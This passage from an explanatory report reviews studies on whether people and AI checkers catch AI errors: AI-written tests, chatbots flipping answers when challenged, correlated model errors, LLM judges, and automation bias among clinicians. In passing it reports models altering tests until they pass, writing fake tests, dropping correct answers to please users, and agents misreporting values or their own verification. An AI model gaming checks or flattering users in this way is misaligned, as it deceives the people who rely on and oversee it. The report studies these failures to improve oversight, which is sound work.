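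### When the AI writes the tests too

When an AI tests its own code, the tests may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the AI wrote `<=` in the booking function because it thought back-to-back bookings clash. It may then write a boundary test for 9–10 and 10–11 that expects True. The function returns True and the test passes. If another programmer later corrects the function, the test will fail, and this false alarm might lead them to put the bug back.

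When a model writes both the code and the tests, they have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same items. Fakhoury and colleagues give an example from a real model's output. The function had to accept text made of two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The model produced three programs and three tests, and only one of each was right. The correct program passed just one test, while a program that wrongly allowed a capital letter passed all three. Ranking the programs by the number of tests passed would have put that faulty program first and the correct one last.

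AI-written tests can still catch slips in carrying out a plan, such as a misspelt variable, even when they can't catch a mistake in the plan itself. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, recommend asking AI for boundary cases that a programmer might overlook. They also advise scientists to specify test cases before asking for any code, and to watch the tests closely afterwards. In their experience, models often change a test until it passes, or write "paper tests" that use made-up data and never run the real program.

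People can combine this advice by letting the AI propose the inputs and deciding the right answers themselves. The club's manager could do this without reading any code. For example, the manager would know at once that someone can book 10–11 when the court is taken from 9 to 10.

Two 2026 studies compared tests written by AI agents with tests written by people. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 205,000 test files from open-source projects without running them. The agent figures below come from a random sample the same size as the human set.

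| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions that check something specific | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Variety of edge cases per file | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Use of zero as an input | 27.7% | 11.2% |
| Signs of possible flakiness per file | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Agents seem to test more standard edge cases, such as zero and empty lists, but their tests may be more flaky. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed, for example because it depends on a random number, so it can raise false alarms about correct code.

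The comparison is less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. Jhanglani and colleagues say their software couldn't recognise a common style of Python test, which undermines their comparison of assertions. They also report that neither agents nor people used a negative number as an edge case in any file. That result almost certainly comes from a bug in the analysis. The software looked for the constant −1, but Python's parser stores −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, so the search could never succeed. Running the software on one file known to contain a −1 would have revealed the problem.

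In *Testing with AI Agents* (2026), Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues examined ten TypeScript projects chosen because agents had added many tests to them. Agents wrote 16.4% of the 2,232 commits that added tests. Their tests usually had simpler logic than tests written by people and more assertions, with a median of two compared with one. In the three projects where the researchers could measure coverage, test-adding commits by both agents and people changed it by less than a quarter of a percentage point on average.

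Coverage is the share of a program that runs during its tests, and it is a poor measure of whether the tests would catch a bug. The booking function has only one line of logic, so a single ordinary test covers all of it and still misses the mistake.

Neither study measured how many bugs the tests caught. Yoshimoto and colleagues suggest mutation testing as the next step. Researchers would make small deliberate changes to working code and count how many cause a test to fail. If they changed `<` to `<=` in a correct booking function, the boundary test would fail and the ordinary test would still pass. This gives a catch rate for tests, as seeded errors do for people. Mutation testing wouldn't reveal a shared misreading by itself, because somebody has to know that the original code is correct.

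### What people ask coding agents to check

Programmers often check an agent's work by telling it to do things like run the tests, confirm that the program compiles, or show a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes. These checks can all reveal a problem, but a person still has to decide whether the tests are the right ones and whether the diff makes sense.

In Baumann and colleagues' records of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all of the code as when they wrote it themselves, so they weren't accepting everything it wrote. Nobody knows how many turns contained a mistake or how many of the objections were justified, so we can't work out from the 46% what share of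 the agent's mistakes users caught.

Users also left out much of what the agents wrote. Across all agents in the dataset, 59.4% of agent-written code ended up in a commit, rising to 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean the code was better or that people examined it less.

Ikram, McNichols and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Trait Analysis*, looked for habits associated with success in 2,774 of these sessions. A language model rated how strongly each session showed various behaviours, including "verification gatekeeping", in which the user insists on tests, inspections or other checks before the agent moves on or declares the work finished. Sessions with more of it had very slightly higher success scores (standardised coefficient 0.014).

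Users who reported bugs with good evidence, such as error logs and steps to reproduce the problem, had slightly less successful sessions (−0.023). The reports probably didn't cause this, since people send error logs when something has already gone wrong.

The success score is a bigger problem. It also came from a language model, which read the conversation and a summary of the agent's actions but didn't test the finished code. If a user never checks anything, the conversation may contain no complaints and look like a success despite a serious bug in the code. A user who runs a boundary test and finds the same bug adds a failure to the record. This could hide much of the benefit of checking. Since the dataset links sessions to committed code, researchers could run independent tests on that code to see whether sessions with more checking left fewer bugs.

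## Does challenging the AI, or asking a second one, expose mistakes?

When there is nothing to run and no source to open, people can still challenge the AI's answer in seconds, but its reply is a poor guide to whether that answer was right. In tests published in early 2026, two of four chatbots abandoned more than half of their correct answers under one kind of challenge. Asking a second model probably works better, but it catches fewer mistakes than people might expect because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

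### Four ways to ask again

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small charity asks a chatbot whether a donated van counts towards the year's income, and it answers no. Under the charity's accounting rules, which the chatbot hasn't seen, the van does count, at the price it would sell for. The bookkeeper vaguely suspects a mistake and could follow up in four ways.

| What the bookkeeper does | What it can add |
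|---|---|
| Types "are you sure?" | The fact that the user has doubts, and perhaps another attempt at the reasoning |
| Asks for the strongest case against the answer | A specific point to look up, such as a rule about gifts |
| Asks again in a fresh session | Another attempt, without the earlier conversation to influence it |
| Asks a different company's model | An attempt by a system with different training |

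None of these gives the chatbot the accounting rules. Pasting in the right page would, and so would a web search that found it.

### What happens after "are you sure?"

*Are You Sure?* (Laban et al., 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which a simulated user challenged a model's first answer. The challenges ranged from a plain "Are you sure?" to a disagreement from someone claiming a PhD in linguistics. Models often abandoned right answers as well as wrong ones, and their accuracy often fell.

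In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) repeated the test on newer models, using 200 maths and reasoning questions. They challenged each first answer in two separate conversations, once with "Are you sure?" and once with "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed, "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed, "You are wrong!" |
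|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 changed more right answers after the polite question than after the flat contradiction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Users can't easily tell how the current version reacts to a particular wording.

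A change of answer is evidence of a mistake only if the model changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones:

odds of a mistake after a change = odds before × (share of wrong answers that change ÷ share of right answers that change)

GPT-5.2 changed 54% of its right answers when asked if it was sure. Even if it had changed every wrong answer, a wrong answer would have been only about 1.85 times (1 ÷ 0.54) as likely to change as a right one. If an answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, seeing the model change it would raise that chance to 17% at most. The true figure is probably lower, but Saadat and Nemzer don't report how often a model swapped one wrong answer for another.

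Gemini 3 Pro's changes were a more reliable sign of a mistake. At least seven of every nine answers it changed after "Are you sure?" had been wrong. But it corrected only seven of its 31 mistakes, so a user who took an unchanged answer as confirmation would have accepted many of the other 24. If it repeated all 24, then 12.6% of the answers it stood by were wrong, compared with 15.5% of its answers before the challenge.

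*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the user's doubt from any new information the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Each row of the table shows a different user reply to those same first answers.

| What the user says next | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks it to answer again | 5 | 0 |
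| Says the answer seems wrong | 71 | 12 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 77 | 1 |

The model mostly adopted whatever answer the user suggested. If a bookkeeper asks "shouldn't the van count as income?", the model may therefore agree whether or not that is right. Doctors had the same problem when they showed the AI their own diagnoses.

Giving a model evidence corrected more mistakes than expressing doubt about its answer. Tran took questions that four models had kept getting wrong and gave each model one sentence from a relevant document. When the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected 67% to 76% of their mistakes. When it didn't, they corrected at most 12% by the study's main scoring method. However, somebody has to find the right sentence, and choosing it for the experiment required knowing the answer.

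Inviting the model to decline exposed more mistakes than asking it to try again, but it also produced many false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice and 62% of those it had got right twice.

### A case can be made against almost anything

Asking for the strongest case against an answer is useful if it turns up a point the user can check. The bookkeeper's chatbot might mention that some charities record gifts at market value, which would lead the bookkeeper to the right page of the rules. But a model can usually write a case against a right answer too, so having one is little evidence that the answer is wrong.

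In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to argue for wrong options in multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. For 89% of the questions, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer and also produced an argument for at least one wrong option. The researchers then showed each model, in a fresh session, an argument against an answer it had got right.

GPT-5.1 dropped its right answer 23% of the time. Across models, the rate ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. Longer arguments made little difference on average, but attributing the argument to the model itself raised GPT-5.1's rate to 30%. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning modes, so models in ordinary use may keep their right answers more often.

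These are all false alarms, because the experiment challenged only right answers. It therefore didn't measure how often a good argument leads the model to correct a wrong answer. The results do show that the user has to judge the argument, since the model may change its answer merely because it was given one.

Asking the AI to defend its answer has the opposite risk. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from an AI. A fluent defence can persuade someone to drop a correct doubt, as seems to have happened with some people who questioned the chatbot's moon-survival ranking.

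### Asking the same model again

Asking the question again in a fresh session removes anything in the earlier conversation that might have misled the model, including the user's own hints. It can also reveal chance errors, because chatbots usually choose words with some randomness and may not repeat the same mistake. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

Tran found that starting a fresh chat fixed none of the 81 trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice. The test was unusually harsh because the model always picked the likeliest next word, so it had little chance of giving a different answer.

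*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 people on a graduate computing course, who put each of their assigned questions to a model 50 times with randomness turned on. On 77% of the graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs. Those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time.

The questions were hard, and GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so strong agreement improved the chance of a correct answer by only four percentage points. Agreement was much more informative for a smaller model told to reason step by step. Its consistent answers were wrong 28% of the time, and I calculate from Ding's figures that the rest were wrong about 62% of the time.

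Both models are old now, but consistency can still mislead because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every session. Ding also found that some of the consistency came from the order of the answer options, so shuffling the options is a better test than pasting in the same question again.

### Why a second model misses the same mistakes

Different models' errors are correlated, because some questions are harder than others and models learn from much of the same text. If two models each get 10% of answers wrong, the second will be right on fewer than 90% of the questions the first got wrong, which is the share you would expect if their mistakes were unrelated.

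The correlation, written φ, is 0 when the errors are unrelated. With equal error rates, it is 1 when both models go wrong on exactly the same questions. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time,

P(both wrong) = 0.1 × 0.1 + φ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + φ × 0.09

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on their safety-related tasks, and 0.41 between a model and a panel of unassisted people.

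| Who checks the first model | φ | Both wrong | Checker right on the first model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checker with unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| A panel of people | 0.41 | 4.7% | 53% |
| Another model | 0.60 | 6.4% | 36% |

The 10% is only an illustration. The people and models in the study were wrong much more often than that, and the correlation could differ on easier tasks.

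If the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.60, the second model is right and the first wrong on 3.6% of questions, and the reverse is true on another 3.6%. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look further, but not a reason to prefer the second answer. Agreement is less reassuring when the models tend to make the same mistakes. If both models always gave the same wrong answer when they were both wrong, about 7% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, compared with 1.2% if their errors were unrelated.

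Models often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A user who takes the majority answer from several chatbots can therefore get a worse answer than the best one would have given alone.

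The amount of overlap depends on the models and the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found average error correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 in two tests of 15 recent models. At those levels, the second model in the 10% example would be right on about half of the first one's mistakes. Models from the same family overlapped slightly more than models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may be less independent checkers. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three older models.

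Asking more models doesn't remove the problem of shared errors. Chen put 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all of them got the same 17 wrong, over twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The answer key may be wrong on some of the 17, but a user consulting several chatbots couldn't tell those cases from errors the models share.

### When the checker can see the evidence

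AI systems increasingly check other AI systems' work, and the information a checker has seems to matter more than the number of checkers. Ghafouri's November study, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), started with 193 correct runs through tasks in simulated patient records, 137 produced by AI agents and 56 scripted. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies with one planted error each, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Six models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

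Each judge's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of their correct counterparts it flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero. The best single judge scored 0.81. Combining all six raised the score only to about 0.85 because their errors largely overlapped.

When judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't pick out the faulty ones. When they could also see the agent's actions and the records it had retrieved, false alarms fell to 7% and they caught most of the errors. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and made judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. In nine of the 40 explanations Ghafouri reviewed, the judge acknowledged that a value contradicted the record but still passed the run. One student in the life-support simulator made the same kind of mistake.

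Combining a majority vote of the judges with a simple rule-based program caught 97% of the planted errors. The program checked, for example, whether the agent had looked up a required lab result. But Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct runs, so it couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them. False alarms matter because if only 1% of runs were faulty, three-quarters of the best judge's warnings would be mistaken.

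An AI can also gather evidence about its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) followed ten coding agents that could run commands and inspect the results. The researchers identified each agent's first complete solution, tested it independently, and compared the result with the agent's own checks.

The agents checked their solutions more than 99% of the time but detected only 61% of the wrong ones. They were right 93% of the time when they reported an error, but when they found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. That 52% would be higher on easier tasks, where more first solutions are right. Still, an agent's report that its code is broken deserves much more weight than its report that everything passed.

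Agents fixed about half of the errors they detected. Their success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. Asking "Are you sure?" didn't produce similar gains in Saadat and Nemzer's test, probably because running a command gives a model new information, unlike a user's doubt.

### Do critics and debates help people?

A better AI checker helps only if people can use its feedback well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of CriticGPT, an AI trained to find flaws in other models' output. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

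Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether opposing arguments help people judge the accuracy of AI-written sentences. The main results cover 280 sentences on which their fact-checking model had low confidence. Without help, people were right 71.3% of the time when the model was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure is a proxy for how often people catch the model's mistakes, and the first is how often they avoided rejecting a correct verdict.

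Some people saw two write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This made no significant difference to their accuracy, whether the model was right or wrong. They may have ignored both write-ups. A single write-up with the model's verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the model was right, but significantly lowered it when the model was wrong.

Raters did best when they saw search results and quoted evidence without the model's reasoning or verdict. Their accuracy rose to 79.3% when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, and the difference from the unassisted group could be due to chance. So the evidence reduced false alarms but didn't clearly help raters catch more mistakes. After the raters had more practice, it no longer helped significantly.

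Showing people alternative answers hasn't reliably helped them catch mistakes either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's two leading answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the model's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right. In two of their datasets, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

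*Adjust for Trust* (2025) had more success by changing which arguments people saw. Its assistant gave arguments against its recommendation when a user's trust was high and arguments for it when trust was low. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8% on decisions made with high or low trust. The supporting arguments may have produced much of that gain, so the study doesn't show how much the opposing arguments helped on their own.

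Full debates have also had some success. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life. They then read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

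The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could have come from people dropping mistaken beliefs and guessing instead. An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a smaller gain of 6.9% from debate and a 1.3% loss when people heard from a single AI adviser. Both results measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of the change came from catching errors and how much from avoiding false alarms.

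Carro and colleagues also tested a setup closer to how people use chatbots. People questioned a single AI for three rounds while it argued for one of the two statements, sometimes the wrong one. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. But the AI had instructions to defend its position, whereas an ordinary chatbot can concede.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a user deciding to challenge a chatbot, so they don't show how much that habit changes the share of mistakes people catch. A direct test would give people a set of answers with planted errors and randomly assign each person to use one of the bookkeeper's four follow-ups or none. It would also have to count how many right answers people abandoned, because a chatbot that readily changes its answers when challenged could make its user look very good at catching mistakes.

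## Is it the habit that matters, or the person who has it?

People who check AI output may also know more, care more about the result or trust the AI less than people who don't. Any of these differences could help them catch errors, so a link between checking and catching errors doesn't prove that checking is the cause. Experience and attitude both matter in the studies below. But catch rates also change when experimenters alter only the procedure or the rewards, so fixed differences between people can't explain everything.

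### How a useless check can look useful

Suppose a publisher has equal numbers of expert and novice editors reviewing AI-written summaries. The experts catch 80% of the errors and the novices catch 20%. The publisher introduces a checklist that doesn't change what anyone catches. Three-quarters of the experts use it, but only a quarter of the novices do.

catch rate with the checklist = 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

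catch rate without it = 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

The checklist seems to add 30 points, nearly as much as the 37-point gap between medical students who opened the drug reference and those who didn't.

If the publisher had tested the editors' knowledge beforehand, it could compare experts with experts and see that the checklist did nothing. But this accounts only for the differences it measured. Comparing each editor's work with and without the checklist accounts for all lasting differences between editors, but not for an editor's suspicion of a particular summary. An editor who uses the checklist only when a summary looks odd will catch more errors on those occasions even if the checklist is useless.

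Assigning the checklist by coin toss solves both problems, because suspicious and expert editors are equally likely to end up in either group. Some people will ignore the instruction, though, so comparing the groups understates what the check does. If the instruction affects catch rates only by getting more people to check, then

effect of checking = difference in catch rates ÷ difference in the share who check

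Suppose 70% of the editors told to check do so, compared with 30% of the others. If the editors told to check catch 50% of the errors overall and the others catch 40%, then checking raises the share of errors caught by 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 percentage points for people who check only because they were told to.

### What experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether experience protects people from wrong advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

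| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were right, so a test using only correct suggestions would have shown almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones but still got most of the mammograms wrong.

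Sánchez points out that real systems make far fewer errors than this and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The table also compares right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done on the same images without advice.

A Swedish experiment did measure that. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 medical students and primary care doctors to diagnose ear problems from 21 photographs of eardrums. The participants then saw the photographs again with diagnoses from an invented AI, 18 of them right and three wrong. I converted the paper's ratios to get the last two columns below.

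| Clinical experience | Right alone, on the three images | Right with the AI's wrong advice | Right answers given up when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 55% | 50% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 52% | 57% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 47% | 60% |

The most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three images fell by 20 points, slightly more than any other group's. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors. They divide the number of right answers people gave up by the number they kept, and treat anything above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. This ratio fell from 1.4 for students to 0.9 for the most experienced doctors, but 0.9 still means that these doctors gave up nine right answers for every ten they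 kept.

Experience did seem to improve judgement. The most experienced doctors kept more of their right answers and corrected more of their wrong ones, so they weren't simply more stubborn.

This evidence comes from three images that participants found hard even without the AI, and the most experienced group had only 34 doctors. The students' 35% is about what they would score by guessing among the three possible diagnoses, so many of the right answers they gave up may have been lucky guesses. Knowledge may help partly by giving people a reason to defend their answers.

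### Are sceptics better judges, or just quicker to object?

People who dislike AI catch more of its mistakes, but they also reject more of its correct work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people in the United States check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with one figure to accept or flag as wrong. The results counted only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

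A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey, so their performance on the task couldn't have influenced their answers. Their attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even after Beck and colleagues allowed for demographics and time spent on the task. The researchers show the size of these differences only in charts.

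Sceptics could have scored higher without being any better at recognising errors, because four of the seven figures were wrong. Someone who flagged every figure would have scored 57%, while someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43%. The table shows two imaginary reviewers who are equally good at telling right figures from wrong ones (both have a d′ of 0.9).

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy if 4 in 7 are wrong | Accuracy if 1 in 10 is wrong |
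|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 77% | 44% | 68% | 58% |
| Enthusiast | 56% | 23% | 65% | 75% |

The sceptic does slightly better when most figures are wrong and much worse when few are. Beck and colleagues' findings fit this pattern, but they would also fit if the sceptics had better judgement. Comparing d′ between people with different attitudes would help to show whether they do. Until someone does this, an employer shouldn't assume that hiring sceptics will improve accuracy, especially if the AI is usually right.

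Knowledge mattered here too. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. The same people checked all of these figures, so differences in attitude or conscientiousness can't explain the drop.

The experiment also randomly varied three features of the task. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the AI's first three figures all correct or all wrong. But people who had to type the correct value after flagging an error flagged fewer figures, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to flag.

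Some people probably accepted figures to avoid the typing. Others may have looked for the right value, found that it matched the AI's, and dropped a mistaken objection. Either way, having to type made people behave a little more like the enthusiasts, even though this requirement was assigned at random, regardless of their attitudes.

Trust in AI may also be partly a willingness to take advice from anyone. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about as much whether it supposedly came from a human expert or an AI. Warnings don't reliably stop people from following wrong advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, people reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

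### Trusting advice less but still taking it

People can also accept much of the wrong advice they get, even if they trust it less than right advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel for *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant judged AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients, and the recommendations were wrong for 11 of them. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right.

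On a seven-point scale, participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones. They still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%), and they rejected 16.5% of the right ones. The 16.5% includes some cases in which time ran out before they answered. Without those cases, they accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the right ones.

The averages don't show that people sensed the errors and accepted them anyway. Suppose half the participants accepted a wrong recommendation and trusted it as much as a right one, while the other half rejected it and trusted it 1.6 points less. Average trust would fall by 0.8 points, even though nobody had accepted advice they doubted. Choudhury and colleagues caution that they didn't test whether individual participants recognised errors before accepting them. Participants also made their decision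 before rating their trust, so some may have given a low rating to match their rejection.

Participants with more than ten years' experience showed a larger difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers don't report whether these participants also rejected more of the wrong advice. Most participants were nurses judging diagnoses, which may not be part of their usual work, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to how often clinicians accept wrong advice in practice.

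### People who like to think

Some people may also catch more errors because they enjoy thinking or are better at it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a cap and a scarf cost £22 together, and the scarf costs £20 more than the cap. Many people would say the cap costs £2, but it costs £1.

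Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

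That last figure overstates how much thinking people surrendered, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway. Some participants would have given them without the chatbot. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted AI more did worse, while people who scored higher on a short reasoning test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking did better. Those who enjoyed thinking consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers, so their advantage may have come mostly from solving puzzles themselves. People with higher reasoning scores, however, followed fewer wrong answers after consulting it.

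The researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot could have raised people's trust in it. Beck and colleagues' survey avoids this problem because it came a week before the task.

Circumstances also made a large difference. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some randomly chosen participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table covers puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

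| | Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | Rejected its right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the catch rate and also reduced false alarms, so people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just becoming more suspicious. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from those two rates, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. Random assignment makes it unlikely that better thinkers in one group explain the difference. But even with payment and feedback, people followed most of the AI's wrong answers.

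The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Money alone had no measurable effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment and helped only a little with the film questions, so feedback may explain much of the improvement here, but the tasks and payments differed too much to be sure. Participants who got both also did better on a puzzle without the chatbot (64.2% right versus 42.4%), so they may have been thinking harder in general rather than checking the chatbot's answers more.

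### Which habits have experimenters assigned?

The best evidence that the person matters comes from the mammogram study. The radiologists all followed the same procedure and saw the same kinds of suggestions, but the most experienced group caught far more errors. The assigned procedure can't explain that difference, although experienced radiologists may also have looked at the images differently.

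The best evidence that habits matter comes from experiments in which researchers decided who would use them. Such experiments exist for only some of the habits in this report.

| Habit | How researchers studied it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Random assignment of trainee teachers | 1.91 times the odds of a right answer when advice was misleading |
| Independent double-checking of medicines | Randomised trial with pairs of nurses | 77.7% of errors caught, compared with 66.3% for single checks |
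| Judging test cases before seeing code | The same programmers tried each method | 84% correct judgements, compared with 40% |
| Opening a drug reference | Students chose when to look | 54.1% of errors caught when the software gave no alert, compared with 17.2% |
| Lateral reading | Comparison of fact-checkers, historians and students | Fact-checkers judged websites best |
| Reading code line by line | Programmers described their own habits | Careful readers reported accepting buggy code less often |

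Challenging a chatbot isn't in the table because none of the studies isolated its effect on how many mistakes users catch.

The table doesn't rank the habits by how well they work. Even the randomised studies only test a procedure imposed for a short time, and people may carry it out less carefully after months of ordinary work.

How well a habit works can also depend on who uses it. In the nurses' trial, independent double-checking helped the experienced nurses but showed no benefit among the newer ones. So a manager who teaches everyone the best checker's routine may see little improvement if the other staff don't know enough to use it well.

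## Can checking be taught?

People who see a machine make mistakes during training catch more mistakes of the same kind afterwards, at least for the next hour or two. The evidence for other kinds of teaching is weaker. In one small experiment, people who had only been warned about mistakes missed far more of them than people who had seen the machine fail. People drilled in a specific routine carry out the steps, but some overlook what the steps reveal.

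### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

Courses on using AI usually warn about its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed such a course. The trial ran from June to August 2025. The 20-hour course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

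The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, ordinary medical references or neither. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases.

Doctors with the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with the flawed suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

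These averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because half of the cases contained none. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole 14-point gap came from the other three cases, where it must have been about 28 points. By the same reasoning, and if all six cases were about equally hard, the doctors put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62% of the flawed cases. That figure doesn't measure how often they caught the error, because about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and some of the others may have been right without ever seeing it.

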